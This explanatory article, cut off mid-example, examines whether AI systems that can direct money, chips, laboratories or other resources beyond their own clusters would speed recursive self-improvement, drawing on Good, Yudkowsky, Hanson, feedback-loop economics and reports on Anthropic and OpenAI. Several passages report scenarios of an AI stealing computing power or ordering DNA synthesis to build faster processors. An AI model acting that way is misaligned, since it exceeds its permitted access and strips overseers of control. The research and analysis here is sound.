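# Whether AI systems that can direct resources outside their own computing clusters would improve themselves faster

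## The question and what counts as an outside resource

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build their successors. The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. AI systems well short of Good's machine now do a good part of AI research, mostly on computers that their developers assign to them. The question is whether progress would compound faster if these systems could also obtain and direct resources beyond those computers, such as money, other people's hardware, laboratories, chip makers, factories and power.

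People use the term in conflicting ways. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly all technology since the first stone tools. The AI developer Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself* (2026), reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says that present trends point toward such a system "given enough compute" (computing power). Most of the question here concerns that condition, since the compute has to come from somewhere. A looser sense suits the question better because it leaves open whether people still take part in the work and whether progress speeds up at all.

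### When a feedback loop accelerates

Most technologies have feedback loops, in which a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Whether a loop makes progress accelerate depends on its strength, which economists measure with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input changes by one per cent and the others stay the same.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this to algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If efficiency is one per cent higher, with the same staff and hardware, the flow of new improvements changes in two ways. The first is a direct effect, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found this effect to be well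 below one per cent. The second is that better algorithms make the AI more capable, so it contributes more to research. The sum of these two effects is the total elasticity. If it is below 1, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. If it is exactly 1, growth is steadily exponential. Self-sustaining acceleration occurs when it is above 1, because the growth rate then keeps rising even though no input from outside the loop grows.

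For example, if a hypothetical laboratory's first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months and the total elasticity stays constant, each later doubling takes 2^(1 − elasticity) times as long as the one before.

| Total elasticity | 1st doubling (months) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 |
| 0.5, with the pace doubled once | 6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
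| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

The row with the doubled pace shows a one-off speed-up, in which the laboratory gets a single resource that makes it twice as fast at every level of efficiency. It reaches each milestone in half the time, which may matter a great deal to its competitors. But every doubling still takes longer than the last, and by the third the laboratory is back to the pace it would have started at without the resource. With an elasticity of 1.5, the intervals shrink so quickly that any number of doublings fits into about 41 months. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion mathematically in this way, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Nothing physical does that, so a more practical definition is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

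An outside resource can enter the arithmetic as a gift of this kind, or it can add a loop of its own. It adds a loop when better AI brings in more of the resource and more of the resource brings better AI. The strength of such a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Take the laboratory at 0.5 again and suppose that one per cent more efficiency brings in one per cent more of some resource. If one per cent more of the resource adds 0.3 per cent to the flow of improvements, the total comes to 0.8, and the doublings take 12, 13.8 and 15.8 months: slower each time, though less so than before. If it adds 0.6 per cent, the total is 1.1 and the doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months. So a loop through the outside world that is too weak to accelerate alone can still carry the whole across the line. (The plain sum holds only when the resource responds at once. For things that pile up over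 years, such as chips, Cunningham and colleagues replace it with a condition on the full matrix of elasticities, whose dominant eigenvalue must exceed 1.)

Outside loops also require a wider range of abilities. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods on a fixed amount of hardware, which takes only the narrow skills that go into better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these skills from the broad capabilities that produce economic value. A system that was very good at speeding up training code and poor at everything else could keep improving AI through the software loop, but it would earn little money and nobody would let it run a laboratory.

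### Where the cluster ends

A system's own cluster consists of the chips that its developer has assigned to it, with the data and software already on them. Anything else useful for AI research is an outside resource, including money, more compute, new data, human labour, laboratories, chips, factories and energy. A second data centre that is busy serving customers is outside until somebody reassigns it to the system, even if the same developer owns it. New data is outside if it comes from measurements in a chemistry laboratory, for example, but not if it is training text that the system writes on its own chips. The developer's staff are also outside the cluster, but they are there from the start, so only additional labour would change anything.

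The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does not separate resources inside the cluster from those outside it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he counts an AI as improving itself whether it rewrites its own code, builds a better chip factory or earns money to buy more server time, because he wants to track the problem-solving capability of the whole, and each of these adds to it. He is surely right that location doesn't matter to the final effect. The distinction is still useful in practice, because work inside the cluster can go as fast as the hardware allows, while anything that crosses the boundary has to wait for sellers, builders, regulators and chemical reactions.

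### Good, Yudkowsky and Hanson on where improvement comes from

Good thought an intelligence explosion was beyond question. Yudkowsky treats it as an open quantitative problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which he explains using k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. An AI that uses its intelligence to become more intelligent has some counterpart of k, and the size of that number determines whether its self-improvement dies away or grows.

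He argues for a large value because an AI could use its gains to change its own size, speed and low-level workings. Humanity has made compounding gains in agriculture, science and computers without being able to change these features of its brains, so he expects an AI's growth curve to rise more steeply. He also thinks an AI could improve a great deal on existing computers, since human ancestors made large cognitive gains without exponentially larger brains. He admits that he sees little way to put a probability on an explosion from added hardware alone.

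Yudkowsky expects an AI's improvement to come mostly from within, with better algorithms mattering most. He expects it to spread onto existing machines before it waits for a new generation of chips, because factories take so long to yield a return. Yet the AI in his illustrative scenario uses many outside resources. It buys or steals time on clustered servers, then emails DNA sequences to commercial synthesis laboratories and uses the resulting proteins to start building faster processors. These goods and services already exist, and the AI supplies the ideas for using them. He called the outcome a "fast, local increase in capability", on a scale of weeks or hours. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later assessment of his predictions, treats that passage as the summary of his position.

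Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted the "local" part. In 2008 blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he starts from the fact that tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in cycles. Short, strong cycles produce bursts of mutual improvement that usually run out quickly. He then imagines a company, UberTool, that keeps its improvements to itself and pushes a set of tools through such a burst until it can enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

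Hanson's test case is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could be tools for improving tools, and whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to the public in 1968. Few groups have had such a head start on such a general technology. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. It had not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubts that a few more key ideas would have saved the team. He argues that most tools also depend on thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

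He restated the argument in a later post on the blog Overcoming Bias, *Foom Debate, Again*. Dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but the overall growth rate has made only three sudden, lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributes those jumps mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He grants that an AI's ability to redesign its own mind would be a new factor, but says that new factors rarely produce a jump.

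Three jumps are a tiny sample, and Hanson calls the prior he draws from them useful but weak. Engelbart's story is good evidence that a lead in tools is not enough when human minds do all the thinking, but it is much weaker evidence about tools that do the thinking themselves. In the debate, Yudkowsky attributes this difference largely to how fast a competitor's output becomes its next input. Open-source chess programs later brought faster progress through shared improvements, which, together with Hanson's argument, persuaded him that a whole ecology of AIs improving one another was "not completely unthinkable".

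Anthropic describes most AI progress as incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. This resembles Hanson's thousands of small insights. But the company also says that its Claude models now excel at this kind of work. If so, AI systems inside one developer's cluster might do much of the work of the community Hanson had in mind. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Anthropic is reporting on its own product and its staff still choose most of the problems.

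If Yudkowsky is right, outside resources are convenient, but an AI that lacks one will often find a way to do without it. If Hanson is right, outside resources are very important, because most improvement comes from outside any single system. But that improvement comes through trade and copying, which reach everyone who takes part, so an AI that controlled a few assets of its own would gain little over one that bought what it needed.

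### Three loops

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill classify the possibilities by what the AI improves. They distinguish a software loop, a chip technology loop and a chip production loop. The software loop covers algorithms, synthetic data, enhancements after training and better use of compute when a model runs. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so that existing factories turn out better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by mining and transporting the raw materials, then building and running the factories.

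The authors expect AI to take over the work in that order, with longer delays at each stage, from training a new model to fitting new technology into a factory to building the factory. The earlier loops keep running when the later ones begin. An explosion could therefore come from software alone, from software and chip technology together, or only from all three. Even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate on its own, the wider combinations could still produce one.

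The disagreement of 2008 continues in arguments about this map. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes two camps. One, mostly people from mathematics, physics, philosophy and computer science, gives most weight to the algorithmic loop, while the other, mostly economists, gives most weight to chips and robotic workers.

Only the software loop stays inside the cluster. The other two loops need outside resources, but they do not cover every use of outside resources, because an AI or its developer can also acquire existing chips. Buying, renting or stealing chips changes who uses them without changing the world's supply. A single developer can keep growing this way until it can acquire no more chips from others. After that, its compute can grow only as fast as the world makes more or better chips. Money and laboratory data are not separate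 categories in this classification either, though each could contribute to any of the three loops.

### Who controls the resource

People can allocate resources to AI because it is useful to them. Customers pay for a product and managers spend the income on more compute, but the AI system makes none of these decisions. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop is "self-evidently" already at work inside AI firms. An AI system has more control when it spends a budget that someone has given it. It might rent servers, order experiments or hire contractors, but the owner sets the limits and can withdraw the budget. A system could also take resources without permission, for instance by breaking into other people's computers. Yudkowsky treats even this as ordinary economics, since an agent may find it worthwhile to steal poorly defended computing power.

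The elasticities don't depend on who obtained the resources. A stolen chip does the same calculations as a rented one for as long as it keeps running. Control affects how much the system can get, how long it waits for approval, and how soon the owner cuts it off. The AI directs resources only when it has a delegated budget or takes them outright. The benchmark for both cases is allocation by people. The effect of AI control is the difference from that benchmark, which could come from quicker decisions, better purchases, or access to things that people would have refused to hand over.

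### Four tests for an outside resource

We should first ask whether a resource relieves a bottleneck, meaning an input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the others are. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data, and compute as possible bottlenecks, and divide compute into training a final model, testing research ideas, and running finished models. Their account of partial progress shows why it matters which input improves. Suppose that training a model takes two necessary steps, each with half of the cost. Making one step free halves the total, but further progress on that step can't reduce it again. Similarly, a large supply of laboratory data does little for a developer whose researchers are waiting for chips.

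How soon an outside resource arrives also matters. Generation time, the time from one improvement to the next improvement it makes possible, can matter as much as the strength of the feedback loop. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear pile, built in Chicago in 1942. It had a neutron multiplication factor, k, of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it relied on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. With the same k from prompt neutrons alone, which emerge almost immediately, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Rented servers and a new chip factory might likewise strengthen a loop by the same amount but have very different effects over the next few years, because the servers would arrive sooner.

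It also matters whether the resource returns to AI research. Revenue can go to shareholders, new chips can serve customers, and robots can build houses. Cunningham and colleagues' formula for economic loops assumes that compute and data accumulate in proportion to output. A developer would fit this assumption if it always put the same share of its income into research compute, even a small share. If that share shrank as the developer grew, its loop would be weaker than the formula implies.

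The last question is whether people would have supplied the resource anyway. If investors would have paid for a data centre regardless of what the latest model could do, its chips speed up research but are an input from outside the loop, and self-sustaining acceleration must continue without growth in such inputs. If people pay for the data centre because the model is useful, there is a feedback loop, but that is no reason to credit it to the AI's control over spending. For example, if an AI system with a purchasing budget orders chips that its developer's managers would have ordered a month later, the system has only moved the order forward by a month.

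## A developer with a fixed amount of compute

If an AI developer can't add chips to its cluster, only the software loop is left. How far that loop goes is the baseline for measuring what outside resources might add. No frontier developer has been in this position. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the compute used in notable training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010. The evidence therefore has to come from mathematical models and from data on a period when hardware was growing fast.

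### From research labour to the condition for acceleration

Many recent models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe research in general:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher, which only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce adds. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth the same workforce can achieve. Percentage growth therefore slows if the number of human researchers is constant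 and β is above zero.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that changes this result. Assume that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the compute that runs them, C, multiplied by how efficiently they use it, so L = C · A. A cluster that can run 1,000 AI researchers today can run 2,000 once efficiency has doubled. Putting C · A in place of L, and dividing both sides by A to get the growth rate, gives

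growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with efficiency and progress accelerates on fixed hardware, while a smaller λ means progress slows. The condition for acceleration is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort. When research effort doubles, efficiency eventually doubles r times. This condition is equivalent to the earlier one, because the direct effect of past discoveries is 1 − β, the contribution of AI labour is λ, and their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β.

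Compute appears in the formula only as a multiplier. Doubling the developer's chips would make growth 2^λ times as fast at every level of efficiency, a one-off speed-up that leaves the exponent on A unchanged. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gets the same result from a different model, in which more compute, money or staff speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. Compute can change that only if it keeps growing because the AI is improving.

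A developer could run a very large number of AI systems as researchers even at today's efficiency. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives about 20 million AI researchers, though they allow for a factor of ten in either direction. They assume that a system with an expert's skills would need no more compute to run than present systems, which nobody can check yet.

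The step L = C · A also depends on what A measures. If A measures how efficiently a finished model runs, the step is natural, because greater efficiency means more copies. If A measures how efficiently a developer can train a model, an improvement yields a more capable model rather than more copies, and Chan and colleagues have to assume that a gain in capability is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers. Ord remarks that the mathematical model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not of intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on their own intelligence.

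### Estimates of r

The main estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used historical data on three subfields of AI research, with the number of people who had published in each as a proxy for research labour. Their central estimates of r, as Chan and colleagues report them, lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. But the 90 per cent credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so in two of the three subfields the data are compatible with a loop that dies away.

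Chan and colleagues calculate that at the central estimates, averaged over the subfields (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of the pace due to software alone, the next three would take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today. With the same β and an r of 0.75, which is inside two of the three intervals, the first four doublings would instead take 4.5, 5.4, 6.4 and 7.6 months.

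An average λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord, following Jones, takes λ to be at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. One possible reason for the high value is that compute grew at the same time as the workforce, so the estimated λ includes some of the effect of compute. This may distort the ratio r less than it distorts λ and β individually, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17.

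Chan and colleagues say the true r may be lower because compute has been growing. Some algorithms, including the transformer architecture behind current language models, bring much larger gains at high levels of compute than at low levels, so a developer with fixed hardware might not have benefited as much from the same ideas. The true r may also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the initial training. They also treat capability gains as equivalent to more researchers, although even a great many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one outstanding one. No one has tested such equations at growth rates far above a few per cent a year.

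The estimates also describe whole fields, while this question concerns one developer, whose researchers read other people's papers and use other people's software. Burtsev's model covers this case with a reproduction number, the counterpart of Yudkowsky's k. Improvements amplify only if this number exceeds 1. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 internally, and each passes on improvements worth another 0.4 to its rival, their combined number is 1.1. Automated research could then accelerate across an industry even though it could not have done so within any single cluster, which is close to what Hanson expected.

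### Whether experiments need more compute

The derivation leaves out the compute researchers need to test their ideas, which is a large omission. Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million AI researchers have to wait for the same hardware, they may achieve little more than a thousand would.

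How much this matters depends on whether labour can substitute for experiments. Better researchers might choose their tests more carefully, learn more from each one, or work out some answers without testing. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute, using changes in the relative prices of the two. They reasoned that a developer will shift towards whichever has become cheaper if it can replace one with the other, but not if it needs both in fixed proportions.

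Their answer depends on how large an experiment has to be. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, on the limited data available, software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Suppose a developer's experiments are informative only at one per cent of the scale of its largest run. If better algorithms double what each chip achieves, the largest run becomes twice as powerful, and the experiments must become twice as powerful too. The developer can still run only as many useful experiments as before, even though its AI workforce has doubled. If experiments of a constant size remained informative, the same improvement would let it run twice as many.

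Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones, and AI systems might find better ways to do this. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on substitution inconclusive. They would like developers to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, though they admit this is expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

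A related problem would remain even if experiments used no compute. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training is about 2.5 times a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Good algorithms may therefore need large training runs to deliver their full gains. In an extreme version, capability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. The real limit is surely less strict, but even a mild one would make the fixed-compute loop weaker than estimates of r imply.

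### How much AI research is automated now

Full automation is still an assumption, but the developers' own figures show fast movement towards it. Anthropic reports that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share in January 2025. It also reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

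All of these figures are self-reported, and they measure how much the companies use AI more than how much it achieves. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist who doubts that an explosion is near, points out that the same Anthropic data contain no cases of AI completing research tasks fully autonomously. He gives more weight to OpenAI's record of real research tasks. Its models succeeded without human help on 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and the result for July alone was much the same.

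METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded at the same rate on coding tasks that take people three hours. Naam concludes that real research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks are different, so the exact ratio means little. The flat line is harder to dismiss, but it fits badly with Anthropic's steep one, and outsiders don't have the data to reconcile them.

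The effect on researchers' output is even harder to establish. Anthropic's staff estimated in early 2026 that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this strictly, to mean that the company would be indifferent between having its AI and having no AI but staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. He calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and unchanged quality is a big assumption.

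### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to ask whether the present mixture of people and AI already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, which resembles r except that research effort includes compute. They set it at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. The second is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. The third is how much capability rises with efficiency. They measure capability by a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

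With those values, acceleration requires each extra point to make research at least 15 per cent more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points double research effort, so for acceleration, effort must at least double whenever efficiency doubles.

To estimate the loop's current strength, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI helped engineers, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI multiplied productivity by four over that interval, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, and the loop is too weak. The paper acknowledges that this calculation is rough. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey about a different model, Mythos Preview, while the score is for Opus 4.8. Putting other values into the same formula shows how much the result depends on that figure.

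| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Gain per point | How many times stronger the loop would have to be |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8 |
| 11.7 times | 15% | 1 (threshold) |

The first two rows show the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey in early 2026. Naam estimates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which is near the top of the table, while Cunningham and colleagues' own number is near the bottom. Optimists and sceptics could therefore disagree largely because they differ in how much they trust engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that research output rises by less than the speed of human tasks, because research needs more than labour.

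An average over 16 points also hides any change in the value of a point. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth about 18 per cent, and the loop would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the value of a point is increasing and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. But given OpenAI's hundredfold increase, research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, and if so, each unit of effort is yielding less.

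### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence is a METR report published on 5 November 2026, after that calculation was made. METR examined Anthropic for the report from 12 August to 29 October. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. For the November report, Anthropic gave METR internal benchmark scores, data on training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency and about 15 interviews with key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

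METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it attributed about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Staff told METR that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people and only slightly from AI working alone.

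METR put little weight on what staff said about their own output. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had said of Mythos 5 a few months before. That figure is close to the last row of the table, but the newest model is presumably well over 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lowers the gain per point. A company whose employees were all 12 times as productive should also have sped up by more than a factor of two.

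Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything confidential and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Another weakness is that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. Benjamin Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that it contains more coding and agentic tasks than Epoch's version, which gives mathematics more weight at the top end. He considers coding and agentic skills more important for starting a feedback loop, so a bias towards them might not be a fault for this purpose.

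A doubling of the pace is a big change for one year, but it doesn't show whether the loop is self-sustaining. AI could have made some parts of research much faster just once, with growth slowing again as the remaining parts took up most of the time. Burtsev argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification, because a system may pass the threshold before anyone notices a change, and a well-funded one can progress quickly while staying below it. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how much each generation of AI contributes to the next over several generations. Anthropic was also adding compute throughout, so its experience can't show how the loop would run on fixed hardware.

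### The length of a cycle

The equations so far treat progress as continuous, as though each improvement took effect as soon as an AI system found it. In practice, someone has to train, test and install a new model first. Ord shows that this delay, called the generation time, determines whether growth can approach a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability would pass every finite level.

Suppose each trip round the loop takes three months, and efficiency doubles on the first trip, quadruples on the second, and rises eightfold and sixteenfold on the next two. After a year, efficiency is 1,024 times its starting level. This growth is faster than exponential, but efficiency is still finite at every date because only finitely many trips fit into any finite period. Now suppose the first trip takes six months, each later trip takes half as long as the one before, and every trip adds the same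 modest amount to efficiency. Infinitely many trips then fit into 12 months, and efficiency grows without limit as that date approaches.

Ord's theorem says that growth has an asymptote only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for missing the other. Generation times can shrink towards zero and still fail the first condition if they shrink too slowly. For example, a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on add up to an infinite total. Since no real training process can become arbitrarily short, Ord considers faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote to be the default form of an explosion.

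Nobody expects infinite capability, so the theorem matters in practice for what happens well before that point. In Chan and colleagues' projection, the last four of the nine doublings take just over three months in total, but a single frontier training run can take three months or more. Unless one run can produce several doublings, or the AI can improve without a full run, it can't improve as fast as projected. Burtsev derives a limit of this kind. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, a small extra gain can grow by at most half every six months, no matter how much research the developer does in between. This limits the speed of an explosion but still allows one that compresses years of progress into months.

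### What outside resources might relieve

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, compute or data would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, having changed its mind several times as it learned more, and it was looking at a company that could go on buying chips. For a developer that can't, there are four bottlenecks that something from outside the cluster might relieve:

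- Compute. More hardware would run more AI researchers, but its greatest value might lie in experiments and larger training runs, especially if experiments have to grow with the frontier or the best algorithms pay off only at scale.
- Data. Models can practise programming and mathematics by checking their own attempts. In fields such as biology, progress may depend on slower and costlier feedback from the physical world.
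- Human labour. People still choose research priorities and rescue AI systems that get stuck. Extra staff would help for as long as some tasks resist automation, and Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on which tasks those will be.
- Elapsed time. More chips can shorten some training runs, and developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without starting again. Other steps have to happen in sequence, and no quantity of resources makes them simultaneous.

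## Revenue that buys more compute

A developer that runs short of compute usually buys or rents more, with money from customers and from investors who expect customers to pay more in future. Some of the new compute goes into training better models, which bring in more money. People make all the spending decisions in this loop, so it is the benchmark for judging whether an AI system with its own budget would improve faster.

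### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn and spend

The best figures are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus the company filed on 26 October before its initial public offering. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, includes third-quarter results. Auditors check the annual accounts in such documents but usually not the figures for part of a year.

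| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Compute and infrastructure ($bn) | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 0.4 | about 2.4 | $0.16 |
| 2025 | 4.6 | 7.3 | $0.63 |
| First half of 2026 | 16.3 | 8.9 | $1.82 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

The 2025 figures come from Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $42 Billion Loss & $518 Billion Spending Plan* (2026), and the 2024 row is calculated from them using the growth rates in the same article. The half-year figures are from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The third-quarter compute figure is the nine-month total in CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) minus the first-half figure.

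In 2024 Anthropic spent about six dollars on compute for each dollar it earned, and investors covered the difference. It made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

Cunningham and colleagues write that laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and only partly on revenue. That was true of Anthropic in 2025, when its operating loss exceeded $8 billion, but is much less true now. According to CNN Chile, by the end of September 2026 the company had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Customers now pay for most of the compute already running. Anthropic still has most of the investors' money, which assures suppliers that it can pay for what it has ordered.

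OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders have only press estimates of its finances. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, the news site The Information estimated OpenAI's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 at about $5.7 billion and its operating margin at about minus 122 per cent, which would mean a loss of about $7 billion in three months. Augment warns that OpenAI and Anthropic may define these terms differently. If the estimate is even roughly right, OpenAI still depends on investors, as Anthropic did a year earlier.

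Investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Its share sale in November raised about another $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

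Some of this money comes from the firms that sell the compute. Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the November shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). A supplier that invests in its customer is partly funding purchases of its own products. This speeds up purchases, but a bad year for AI would reduce the developer's income and its funding at the same time.

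Not all of the compute goes to AI research. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026, compared with at least $1.2 billion a year earlier. This spending rose from about half of the company's compute bill to two-thirds, but fell from $1.03 to $0.36 for each dollar of revenue. The fall relative to revenue is more likely because revenue grew faster than suppliers could deliver chips than because the company wants to pay out profits. Nothing in its structure suggests such a wish. Its seven founders will together control 50.1 per cent of the ordinary shareholder vote, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan.

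### A worked example

The equation for a fully automated software loop gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, in terms of compute, C. To see what purchases do to it, take λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, which are round numbers for illustration and not estimates. Then r = 0.8, so the loop is too weak to accelerate on fixed hardware:

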